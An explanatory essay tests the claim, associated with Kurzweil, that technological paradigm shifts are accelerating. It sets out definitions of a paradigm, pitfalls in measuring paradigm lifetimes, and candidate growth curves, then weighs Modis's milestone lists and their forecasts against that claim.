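# Are technological paradigms getting shorter? Claims of shrinking lifetimes and the historical evidence

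## What is a technological paradigm, and how is its lifetime measured?

A technological paradigm is a basic approach to a class of technical problems, which engineers keep improving until a different approach replaces it. Computers ran on vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits, which pack many transistors onto one chip. Airliners used piston engines and propellers before switching to turbofans, a kind of jet engine. Many writers hold that such replacements are coming faster and faster. The best known, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Whether the historical evidence supports this depends a good deal on what counts as a paradigm and which period one measures.

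### Dosi's definition and Kurzweil's

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) defined a technological paradigm as a "pattern of solution to selected technological problems" that rests on selected scientific principles and material technologies (quoted in Marsili, 1999, *Technological Regimes*). He adapted the idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described science as long periods of routine work within a shared framework, broken by occasional revolutions. A paradigm consists of a model of the technology, such as the microprocessor, and the set of problems that model poses, such as how to raise computing capacity and shrink the components. Engineers work on those problems and leave others alone, so improvement runs in a fairly steady direction, which Dosi called a technological trajectory.

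A paradigm therefore includes more than a device. In *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, Cimoli and Dosi (1995) also include the knowledge behind it, some of it unwritten, and the ways of thinking that engineers in a field share about how to improve things.

By this definition, we can test whether a paradigm has shifted by checking whether the problems engineers work on have changed. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, apply this test to electronic components. Engineers who improved vacuum tubes worried about heat loss, the quality of the vacuum, size and reliability. With solid-state components such as the transistor, heat loss mattered less and miniaturization mattered much more. Dosi and Nelson call any advance along an existing trajectory "normal", however big or fast it is, and reserve "radical"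 for innovations linked with a change of paradigm. By that standard, the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two or three years for decades is normal progress.

The test does not always give a clear answer. Dosi and Yu (2018) concede in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development* that normal advances sometimes mix with new sources of knowledge, and no clear revolution separates the old approach from the new. Their example is industrial automation as it converges with artificial intelligence, and they think biotechnology and drugs may be another. In such cases the start date is a judgement call, and any lifetime computed from it depends on that judgement.

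In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defines a paradigm in terms similar to Dosi's, as a method or approach to solving a problem, but applies the word to almost anything. His example of shrinking the transistors on an integrated circuit would fit Dosi's definition too. But he also writes that the first cells introduced "the paradigm of biology", and that the evolution of a thinking species with thumbs was a paradigm shift from biology to technology. He places sharp edges, fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web in the same accelerating series. He also equates the paradigm-shift rate with "the overall rate of technical progress", whereas Dosi distinguishes the two because a great deal of technical progress takes place without a paradigm shift.

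A third usage falls between the other two in breadth. The economist Carlota Perez writes of "techno-economic paradigms", such as electricity or information technology, each of which transforms most of an economy. Dosi and Yu describe one of these as a constellation of paradigms in their own narrower sense. Coccia (2006), in *Classifications of Innovations Survey and Future Directions*, reports that, according to Perez, such changes come perhaps twice a century. Coccia complains more generally that economists use one name for different kinds of innovation and different names for the same kind, which makes their studies impossible to compare.

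### Four quantities

Suppose everyone agreed on a list of paradigms. There would still be at least four things to measure:

- The **succession interval** is the time from the start of one paradigm to the start of the next. One divided by this interval is the paradigm-shift rate, the number of shifts per year.
- The **lifetime** is the time from a paradigm's start until it loses its leading place to a successor.
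- The **adoption time** is the time a technology takes to go from one share of users to a higher share, say from 10% of households to 50%.
- The **improvement rate** is how fast performance, or performance per dollar, rises. Engineers often give it as a doubling time.

Kurzweil tends not to distinguish between these. When Dag Spicer (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil Interview*, asked him to explain his view of the future to a bright twelve-year-old, he said in a single sentence that the first paradigm shifts, such as stone tools and fire, took tens of thousands of years, that the printing press took two centuries, and that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the population. The telephone figure is an adoption time. The printing press figure probably is too, because Kurzweil writes on the website Edge that the press took "a century or so to be adopted" (half the length he gave Spicer).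 It is unclear what the stone-tool figure measures, but it is almost certainly not the time stone tools took to reach a quarter of the population.

An invented example shows how much the quantities can differ. Technology A starts in 1900, B in 1940 and C in 1960. A and B each last 50 years, and C still leads in 2026.

| Technology | Starts | Loses the lead | Interval to next start | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
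| A | 1900 | 1950 | 40 years | 50 years |
| B | 1940 | 1990 | 20 years | 50 years |
| C | 1960 | not yet | not yet known | at least 66 years |

The interval between starting dates has halved, from 40 years to 20, so by that measure the paradigm-shift rate has doubled. Lifetimes have not shortened, though, and the newest technology has already outlasted the other two. Both findings are correct, because how often new technologies start is a separate measurement from how long they last.

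The gap between the two answers comes from overlap. A lifetime is the succession interval plus the time the successor needs, from its own start, to take the lead:

$$\text{lifetime} = \text{succession interval} + \text{takeover time}$$

For A this is 40 + 10, and for B it is 20 + 30. Inventors produced a rival to B sooner, but the rival took longer to win. If intervals keep shrinking while lifetimes hold steady, the number of approaches competing at once must keep rising. On average, that number equals the lifetime divided by the interval, so with 50-year lifetimes it rises from 1.25 to 2.5 when the interval falls from 40 years to 20.

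The table doesn't determine the other two quantities, speed of adoption and rate of improvement. B could have spread through the population twice as fast as A and still have lasted 50 years. C's performance could have doubled every year or every decade. Rapid improvement may well keep a paradigm in the lead for longer, because a newcomer then has to catch up with a technology that is still getting better.

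Real cases are harder to measure than A, B and C because somebody has to choose the dates. Piston-engined airliners are one of the better documented cases. Frenken and Leydesdorff (2000), in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, describe how the Douglas company scaled up one successful design, from the DC3 of 1936 to the DC7 of 1956, doubling the speed and multiplying range and maximum take-off weight by five. But propellers work badly as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, and engineers could see that vibration and heat would make further scaling increasingly difficult. They tried several alternatives, and the turbofan eventually became the basis of a new paradigm. Frenken and Leydesdorff conclude more generally that paradigms have life cycles because a design principle works only within a limited range, beyond which engineers need a different structure.

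The measured length of the piston paradigm depends on which start date is chosen. When the DC7 appeared, the paradigm had run for 20 years counting from the DC3, or 43 counting from 1913, where Frenken and Leydesdorff's data begin. The end date needs a rule as well. Airlines still fly propeller aircraft on short routes, now with turbine engines, so defining the end as the disappearance of propellers would give no end date yet. The definition used here therefore ends a paradigm's lifetime when it loses the leading place. Any rule works for a comparison as long as the researcher applies the same one to old and new paradigms.

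### Unfinished lifetimes

We know only that Technology C's lifetime is at least 66 years. Statisticians call such an observation *censored* because they know a lower limit on the value but not the value itself. Every study of recent technology has this problem, as do medical trials that end while some patients are still alive.

Recent paradigms look too short-lived if a study leaves out censored lifetimes, meaning those that have not yet ended, or counts the age so far as the final lifetime. Suppose ten technologies started in 1900 and ten in 2000, and in each group five last 10 years and five last 50. The true average is 30 years in both groups. An observer in 2026 has complete records for the 1900 group and correctly finds an average of 30, but in the 2000 group only the five short-lived technologies have ended. Leaving out the other five gives an average of 10 years for that group, and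 counting them at their present age of 26 gives 18. Both methods show a steep fall in lifetimes that did not happen.

Counting only finished lifetimes biases the data toward shorter ones for more recent technologies. A technology that started in year $s$ can have a finished lifetime by year $T$ only if it lasted no more than $T - s$ years, so the later it started, the shorter its lifetime must be to be counted.

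The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses unfinished cases for as long as they have been observed. At each age $t_i$ at which some technologies end, the researcher counts how many end, $d_i$, and how many were still running just before, $n_i$. The estimated share that survives beyond age $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In the example, both groups have ten technologies running just before age 10 and lose five of them at that age, so the estimate is 1 − 5/10, or one half, for both 1900 and 2000, and the false decline disappears. The method can't produce estimates for the 2000 group beyond age 26, because those data don't exist yet. It also works best with many cases, but a single industry may have only four or five paradigms, the last of which is usually still running.

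### Paradigms inside paradigms

The electronic computer is a paradigm for processing information. The integrated circuit is a paradigm for building computers, and each generation of chips is a way of making integrated circuits. The broadest of these has to last at least as long as any one of the narrower paradigms that succeed each other within it, and it usually lasts much longer.

Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs, technological innovations*, treat products as nested hierarchies of systems, subsystems and components, each with its own cycle of change. Designs may change quickly at one level while staying the same at another. In one case from their survey, the hard disk drive industry moved from removable disk packs to fixed disks, an architecture known as the Winchester drive, and then went through a series of disk diameters from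 14 inches down to 2.5. Counting diameters gives five designs over the same period in which counting architectures gives one. Murmann and Frenken found that researchers were not very consistent about which level they studied, which helps explain why the studies' results were hard to reconcile.

For aircraft, the measured lifetime depends heavily on whether one counts models or paradigms. Frenken and Leydesdorff found that Douglas brought out a new model every 5.6 years on average, Boeing every 6.2 and Fokker every 8. Over the 84 years of their data, they identify two paradigms, the piston propeller and the turbofan. A historian who listed engine types for the early decades and individual models for the later ones would see intervals fall from decades to about six years, entirely because the level changed. A fair comparison has to stay at one level, unlike a series that starts with the origin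 of cells and ends with the World Wide Web, which runs on the internet, which in turn runs on computers.

### Three shapes of change

Claims about acceleration also differ in the curve they assume. Most charts in this debate use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. In the formulas below, $y$ is the growing quantity, such as the paradigm-shift rate, and $t$ is the date.

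**Exponential** growth multiplies $y$ by the same factor in every equal span of time:

$$y = y_0 \, e^{rt}$$

The proportional growth rate $r$ is constant, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the shift rate grows this way, succession intervals shrink by the same factor in each equal span of calendar time, approaching zero but never reaching it.

A **logistic** curve starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling $K$:

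$$y = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

On an ordinary scale, the logistic curve is S-shaped and steepest at the midpoint $t_0$, where $y$ is half of $K$. On a logarithmic scale, it starts as a nearly straight line and gradually flattens. Its proportional growth rate is $r(1 - y/K)$, which is still 95% of its starting value when $y$ reaches 5% of $K$, so logistic and exponential curves are hard to distinguish from early data. If the rate of paradigm shifts followed a logistic curve, the intervals between shifts would shrink for a while and then settle at a fixed length.

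**Hyperbolic** growth runs to infinity at a definite date $T$:

$$y = \frac{C}{T - t}$$

Here the proportional growth rate rises as $T$ approaches. If $T$ is 100 years away, $y$ doubles after 50 years, again after another 25, and again after another 12.5. On a logarithmic scale, the curve bends upward and becomes vertical at $T$. The time $y$ takes to grow by a given factor is proportional to the time left before $T$ and reaches zero on that date.

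Exponential and hyperbolic shortening are easy to confuse. Intervals that halve every decade shorten exponentially. If each interval is instead half as long as the one before, the shortening is hyperbolic: intervals of 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on add up to 100 years, so infinitely many shifts would have to fit in before a fixed date. Kurzweil explains that a mathematical singularity arises from dividing a constant by a number that approaches zero, which is the hyperbolic formula, but he adds that growth rates in his own forecast stay finite. He means exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially. That also bends upward on a logarithmic scale, so an upward bend alone does not prove that growth is hyperbolic.

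Some charts use a logarithmic scale on both axes and plot each interval against the time remaining before some end date, often the present. On such a chart, hyperbolic shortening appears as a straight line and exponential shortening as a curve.

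## What did Kurzweil claim, and what does the claim predict?

The American historian Henry Adams tried to put numbers on accelerating history before Kurzweil did, in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he dated 1 January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams took the word "phase" from chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He proposed that human thought also passes through phases and changes suddenly from one to the next. His phases are much broader than technological paradigms. A religious phase came first, then a mechanical one that began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, then an electric one, and last an "ethereal" one, named after the ether that physicists of his day believed filled all space.

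Under Adams's rule, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is 17.3, which he rounded to 17.5, so the electric phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4.2, so the ethereal phase would end in 1921 and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities". Run backwards, the rule gives the religious phase 300 squared, or 90,000 years. Adams also tried a mechanical phase of 400 years, which makes the next two phases last 20 and about 4.5 years, so the ethereal phase ends around 2025.

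Adams did the arithmetic correctly, but the answer depends on the unit of time. 300 years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would have lasted 5 years instead of 17. The rule also doesn't produce an end date. Repeated square roots approach 1, so the later phases would each last a little over a year, without end. Adams's history stops in 1921 only because he could not imagine a phase beyond pure thought. He was fairly open about how speculative this was, and wrote that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing".

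Adams did anticipate Kurzweil in one estimate. He calculated that the force available to society, whether in horsepower, calories or volts, was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800. It had "doubled ten times over", or once a decade. But this measures growth in available power, not how often one phase replaces another.

### The claim and its later versions

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that the paradigm-shift rate "is currently doubling (approximately) every decade", and that paradigm-shift times are therefore halving at the same pace. He adds that the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially. If so, the doubling time is a decade only around 2001, and it should be longer before then and shorter afterwards.

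Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, repeats the claim in slightly different words, saying the rate is "right now doubling every decade". At one point he describes it as the rate "at which we change fundamental technical approaches", which is close to Dosi's idea of a paradigm shift. Later in the chapter he describes it as "technical innovation", which is much broader. He treats the improvement of information technology separately, and says its performance per dollar doubles about every year.

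Kurzweil's most recent version of the claim is much narrower. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps 2045 as the date of the Singularity, his name for a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The book also keeps the name "law of accelerating returns", but in the introduction and first chapter the law is that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. These chapters give no doubling time for paradigm shifts.

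Kurzweil's later figures put the doubling time for computing per dollar at about sixteen months, longer than the one year he gave in 2001 and 2005. He calculates that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have multiplied it by about 262,000. Computing had been his clearest example of growth that itself speeds up, with a doubling time that fell from three years early in the twentieth century to one year at its end. On his later figures, the doubling time has stopped falling and may have risen.

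### The theory behind the number

Kurzweil (2004) explains in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that technological progress feeds back on itself, because each stage of technology supplies tools for making the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they were using workstations that worked out many of the details of new computers. Success then attracts resources. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects, but by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year and its research budgets had grown accordingly. Kurzweil expects better tools to produce exponential growth, and the extra money to raise the growth rate itself.

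No single paradigm can sustain this growth forever, because each one follows an S-curve and levels off as the method exhausts its potential. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller without losing the vacuum. As a paradigm matures, research money flows to possible successors, and usually one of them already works in some niche. By about 1960, when vacuum tubes reached their limit, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. The successor then begins its own S-curve, and the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth over the long run.

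Kurzweil does not expect the series to end soon, because the tools keep improving and changing market conditions keep supplying new options. In 2005 he accepted the objection that people could not keep up with ever faster shifts, but he expected machines that improve their own designs to keep the trend going.

This theory gives a reason for performance to keep growing exponentially, but exponential growth doesn't require paradigms to get shorter. Suppose every computing paradigm has room for a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, before it runs out. If performance doubles every three years, every paradigm lasts about 30 years and performance still grows exponentially.

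Lifetimes shrink in this example only if the doubling time shrinks. On Kurzweil's figures, the doubling time fell from three years to one over the twentieth century, which would cut the lifetime from 30 years to 10, or by half about every 63 years. Lifetimes would halve every decade only if later paradigms also had much less room for improvement than earlier ones, which the theory does not imply. The ten-year halving time therefore has to come from historical data.

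### What a doubling every decade adds up to

Kurzweil measures progress by how many years it would take at the rate of progress in 2000. By this measure, he says, the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress, and the 25 calendar years after 2000 will produce 100. In 2001, he estimated that the whole twentieth century had produced 25 years of progress. In 2004 and 2005, his estimate was 20.

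These totals are easy to check. Set the rate in 2000 to 1. After $t$ years it is $2^{t/10}$, and the progress made so far is the area under the curve:

$$P(t) = \int_0^t 2^{s/10}\,ds = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/10} - 1\right)$$

Most of Kurzweil's numbers are higher than this formula gives. He seems to have applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then counts as 10 years at double speed, the next as 10 years at four times the speed, and so on, for a total of 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

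| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Steady doubling | Each decade at its final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 25, later 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 25 years from 2000 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Twenty-first century | 20,000 | 14,800 | 20,460 |

The overcount makes little difference to his broader comparisons. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so the twenty-first century gets about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth by either method. In *The Singularity*, a talk published on Edge, Kurzweil said that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the twentieth century, while steady doubling gives 4.7 times.

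Kurzweil describes a debate in which a Nobel Prize winner said that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said this would take only 25 calendar years because the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace it would take 30 years, so a forecast made in 2001 should have pointed to 2031, not 2026. Engineers have not yet built such machines, but this is weak evidence against the doubling, because the forecast depends just as much on the guess that a hundred years of work remained.

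Another of Kurzweil's examples has caused a misunderstanding. In 2005 he wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the same amount again only seven. The formula gives 12.6 and 6.6 years. Michael Bess's *Appendix L*, an online essay on Kurzweil, continues the sequence by halving each step, to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. After fifteen steps, about 27 years into the future, a step takes roughly eight hours, and Bess concludes that the reasoning becomes absurd.

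But Bess's sequence is hyperbolic, and a steady doubling every decade is only exponential. With steady doubling, the first two steps take 12.6 and 6.6 years, and the next three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The fifteenth takes about eleven months and ends 44 years after the start. Bess has a good objection to hyperbolic growth, but it doesn't apply to Kurzweil's claim.

Kevin Drum made a similar extrapolation in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). One of Kurzweil's charts of historic milestones stopped about thirty years before his book appeared. Drum extended it to 2005 and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. He said such a chart shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis.

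He is right, since the chart's time axis counts years before the present and cannot show future dates. But this also means that the chart's straight line is not evidence for a halving every decade. Kurzweil pointed Drum to his chart of adoption times for a trend that could be extended, but adoption times are a different quantity from succession intervals.

### Projecting the claim forwards and backwards

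Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that paradigm shifts were taking only a few years. If "a few" means four and shift times halve every decade, they would have halved two and a half times by 2026, and a shift should now take about eight and a half months.

The same rule quickly breaks down when applied to earlier dates. It gives 128 years for a shift in 1951, although the transistor and the integrated circuit appeared only eleven years apart, around 1947 and 1958. It gives about 4,100 years for a shift in 1901 and about 5 × 10³⁰ years for one in AD 1001, which is far longer than the age of the universe.

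Kurzweil does not believe this about the past, since he writes that by AD 1000 a shift took "only a century or two". If that means 150 years, and "a few years" in 2001 means 4, shift times halved a little over five times in a thousand years, or about once every 190 years. (The range is about 165 to 230 years if "a century or two" means 100 to 200 years and "a few years" means 3 to 5.) At that average pace, a shift in 2026 would take 3.7 years, hardly less than in 2001.

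The two halving times, 190 years and 10 years, are compatible only if the pace of shortening has itself increased enormously. Reconciling them therefore depends on the word "currently" and on the remark in brackets about growing acceleration. Other statements in the 2001 essay are consistent with such an increase. Kurzweil says that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the previous nine centuries combined, which requires the rate of change to double at least once a century. He also says that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more change than the whole of the nineteenth, which requires the rate to double about every twenty years or faster.

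A simple curve of this kind has shift times that shrink at a rate which itself grows exponentially:

$$T(t) = 4\exp\left[-\frac{k}{a}\left(e^{a(t-2001)} - 1\right)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the shift time in years and $t$ is the date. The constant $k$ is 0.0693, which means that in 2001 shift times are halving every ten years, and $a$ is 0.0191, chosen to give a shift time of 150 years in AD 1001. With these values, the halving time itself halves every 36 years.

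| Year | Halving every 10 years | Halving every 190 years | Halving that speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 5 × 10³⁰ years | 150 years | 150 years |
| 1901 | 4,100 years | 5.7 years | 88 years |
| 1951 | 128 years | 4.8 years | 37 years |
| 2001 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2026 | 8.5 months | 3.7 years | 5 months |

The last column is the most charitable reading of Kurzweil, since it gives believable numbers for the past and still has shift times halving every decade in 2001. However, its halving time in 1901 is 68 years, which is too long to fit his remark about the early twentieth century. More importantly, the curve's two adjustable constants were chosen to match two of his statements, which are rough impressions rather than measurements, so the curve is not evidence that shift times actually shrank this way.

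### What would refute the claim?

If "currently" limits Kurzweil's claim to the doubling time around 2001, most historical evidence could not refute it. For example, the claim could still be true if shifts came at a steady pace between 1800 and 1900.

Kurzweil says that the acceleration is growing, so the halving time since 2001 should have been a decade or less. His forecast of 20,000 years of progress also requires the doubling to continue for the whole century. The interval between paradigm shifts should therefore be less than a fifth as long in 2026 as it was in 2001. His phrase "a few years" is vague, and one of his own charts puts fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web, but a test of the claim needs only the ratio between earlier and later intervals.

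A fair test would compare technologies at the same level, date them all by the same rule and allow for paradigms that have not yet ended. If the intervals since 2001 are about as long as those of the late twentieth century, the claim is false for those technologies. Rough dates should be enough to detect the predicted effect, because even if shift times halved only every twenty years, the intervals should have fallen by more than half since 2001.

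It is less clear which shifts to count, because Kurzweil doesn't say whether he means shifts across all of technology or within a single field. Starting from one shift every four years in 2001, a rate that doubles every decade gives about seventeen shifts by 2026. Seventeen new approaches across all of technology would be easy to list, and the total could rise simply because engineers work in more fields than before, without any paradigm having a shorter life. Seventeen shifts within one field is a much bolder prediction, and it has failed for computer hardware, where the integrated circuit led in 2001 and still leads. Only the single-field version implies that paradigms are getting shorter.

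Economic growth may offer a way to test the claim without deciding what counts as a paradigm. In a 2005 article about Kurzweil's forecast on the economics site Econlib, Arnold Kling reasoned that if the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. It would rise from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next decade and 14% in the decade to 2025, enough to multiply output per hour about sevenfold in twenty years. Output per person in the United States grew by less than half over those twenty years.

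So Kling's forecast clearly failed, but Kurzweil's claim implies that forecast only if productivity keeps pace with innovation. Several of Kling's readers doubted at the time that it would. Barkley Rosser pointed out that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades with only minor changes in productivity growth, as one would expect if research brings diminishing returns. Bernard Yomtov observed that his computer was many times more powerful than the one he had owned five years earlier, but he did not get nearly that much more work done on it.

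## Do lists of historic milestones show intervals shrinking?

Kurzweil's broadest evidence that change is speeding up comes from dated lists of great events, which he plots in *The Singularity Is Near* on charts titled "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is an event, such as the origin of life or the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. In the best-known version, both axes are logarithmic. One list dates the industrial revolution to 225 years before 2000 and modern physics to 100 years before 2000, so the industrial revolution appears at 225 on the horizontal axis and 125 on the vertical.

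The points on these charts lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present. A billion years ago the next event was hundreds of millions of years away, while a century ago it was decades away. These gaps are succession intervals. The charts don't show lifetimes, because most of the developments on them, such as farming and writing, never ended.

The data behind the first chart are hard to trace. A note on the book's website, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cites scientific papers on individual events, such as early signs of life in Greenland's rocks. But the researcher Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, could not find out where Kurzweil got the list as a whole. Another chart, "Canonical Milestones", has a well-documented source in the work of Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant.

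### How Modis built his list

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, wanted to measure how complexity has grown since the Big Bang. There is no agreed way to measure complexity, so he inferred it from the spacing of major events. His first attempt used 20 milestones he had brainstormed with colleagues, and critics objected that his selection could be biased.

Modis then looked for lists that other people had made, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar (47 events), a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History (20 events), and a list from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis ended up with 13 lists and 302 dates. He added the thirteenth list himself, partly because only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format blurred the recent dates.

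To merge the lists, Modis sorted the dates into buckets that were wider for earlier dates. He chose the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates, and used the peak of the cluster as the date of a single "canonical" milestone. This gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a combined milestone for the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dated 1995. Many combine quite different events. The milestone for 1950, for example, covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik.

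Next, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Rearranged, this gives

$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where $\Delta C_i$ is the complexity that milestone $i$ adds, $I$ is its importance and $\Delta T_i$ is the interval that follows it. He argued that the most important milestones of all must be of roughly comparable importance, and treated $I$ as the same for every one. The complexity of a milestone is then simply a constant divided by an interval. If the constant is 1, modern physics in 1900 scores 1/50, or 0.020, because the next milestone came 50 years later. The 1950 milestone scores 1/45, or 0.022.

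Modis's measure of complexity is therefore the same as the paradigm-shift rate, and it uses only the milestones' dates as data. The last milestone cannot be scored until the next one occurs, which leaves 27 values.

### Two curves through the same points

Modis fitted two curves to these values. One is an exponential, and the other is the bell-shaped curve that shows how fast a logistic curve is rising at each point:

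$$C(x) = e^{ax+b} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(x) = \frac{Ma}{\left(1+e^{-a(x-x_0)}\right)\left(1+e^{a(x-x_0)}\right)}$$

$a$, $b$, $M$ and $x_0$ are constants to be fitted, and $x$ is the milestone's position in the list. Modis used position instead of date because recent milestones are so crowded together that neither curve could fit them on an ordinary time axis.

This choice changes the meaning of "exponential". In the fitted curve each interval is 47% as long as the one before, so in calendar time the shortening is hyperbolic. The intervals after 1995 would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, about 25 years in all. Infinitely many milestones would have to occur by about 2020. (Modis counted from 2000 instead of 1995, and put the end at 2026.)

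The logistic version rises almost identically at first but peaks at $x_0 = 27.89$, which corresponds to about 1990. The interval is shortest at the peak, at 38 years, and then lengthens to 45, 69 and 124 years. Modis expected some such limit because, although complexity produces more complexity, a system with too many connections becomes less able to adapt. He also concluded that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but the spacing of a few recent events is weak evidence for that.

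Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential. These percentages come from a chi-squared test, which compares the misfit between curve and data with the size of the expected errors. If the exponential were true, there would be about a 30% chance of random errors producing a misfit at least as large as the one Modis found. For the logistic, the figure is 70%. Both curves pass by the usual standards. The percentages are not the probabilities that each curve is right, and they add up to 100 only by coincidence.

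The logistic fits better, even allowing for its extra adjustable constant. But Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, says that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point, the interval from 1950 to 1995. The exponential predicts 29 years for that interval, which actually lasted 45. The case for a slowdown therefore rested largely on one interval and on an error estimate that Modis had to assume, because his clusters for the past hundred years contained only one date each.

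Modis found seven periods in the list when intervals shrank, separated by periods when they stayed about the same. The last period of shrinking began with the Renaissance and ended with modern physics around 1900. He concluded that complexity grew at a high but fairly constant rate through the twentieth century, and that the main acceleration came earlier, around the time of the steam engine. He drew the curves for these seven periods of shrinking intervals by eye because each covers too few points for a proper fit.

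As a further check, Modis applied his method to 13 "critical transitions" from a book by Richard Coren. The peak fell around 1860, 130 years earlier than with his own list. He thought this was good agreement for such a short list, but admitted that it was fortuitous.

### How the forecasts turned out

The two curves made very different predictions for the years after 1995.

| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential | Logistic |
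|---|---|---|
| First | 2008 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |

In the 2002 article, Modis gave 2038 for the first logistic date, again because he counted from 2000. In his later papers, he counts from the last milestone, in 1995, as his formula requires.

The exponential curve's predictions have failed. Modis (2020) reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with the same title as the original article, that none of the first three milestones the curve predicted had appeared. He also did not find the two more it predicted by 2021. He saw many smaller advances, but nothing on the scale of the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

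Modis judged his own forecasts, and someone else might have judged them more generously. Counting social media as a milestone of around 2008, for example, would give the exponential one correct prediction. But it is hard to think of five events between 2008 and 2021 that were each as important as nuclear energy, let alone the endless series that the curve implies.

The logistic forecast did better, though not as well as Modis suggests. In 2020 he thought the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years earlier than forecast. His dates mark when society began to feel a technology's effects, so 2023 is a reasonable choice.

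The interval after 1995 therefore lasted 28 years, closer to the logistic's forecast of 38 than to the exponential's 13. But the logistic also implied that no interval would ever be shorter than 38 years, and this one was. Modis writes that the arrival of AI seems to reinforce his conclusion that change has reached its peak. AI's arrival supports a weaker conclusion, that intervals are shrinking much more slowly than the exponential predicted.

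### The intervals in the newer list

The 2025 paper uses a new list that begins with the domestication of fire and covers only human history. Modis combined Sagan's and Boyer's lists with one he had compiled with a colleague and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences and added a few suggestions from scientists. He then reduced the resulting 128 dates to 14 milestones. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives these in a short table, and subtracting the dates gives the most recent intervals.

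| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press (1513) | Industrial revolution (1800) | 287 years |
| Industrial revolution (1800) | Modern physics, electricity, cars (1903) | 103 years |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars (1903) | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor (1949) | 46 years |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor (1949) | Internet, genome sequencing (1995) | 46 years |
| Internet, genome sequencing (1995) | AI, big data, social media (2023) | 28 years |

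The intervals have shrunk by a factor of ten since the Renaissance, but the shrinking has become less regular. From the first interval in the list, the 400,000 years after the domestication of fire, to the 46 years after 1903, each interval was on average about 40% as long as the one before. The next interval, from 1949 to 1995, was also 46 years, and the one after that was 61% as long. If the earlier pattern had continued, the milestone after 1949 would have come in about 1968 instead of 1995.

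These figures also give a much longer halving time than Kurzweil's ten years. Between the interval that began in 1513 and the one that began in 1995, interval length halved about every 140 years. The last two intervals alone, the choice most favourable to Kurzweil, give a halving time of about 64 years.

The most charitable reading of his claim has the halving speed up gradually and reach once a decade only in 2001. Starting from 46 years in 1949, the interval that began in 1995 should have lasted about seven years. It lasted four times as long. This is evidence against the ten-year figure for milestones of this size, as long as one accepts the list. (Modis has himself wondered whether milestones crowd together only because people remember recent events better.)

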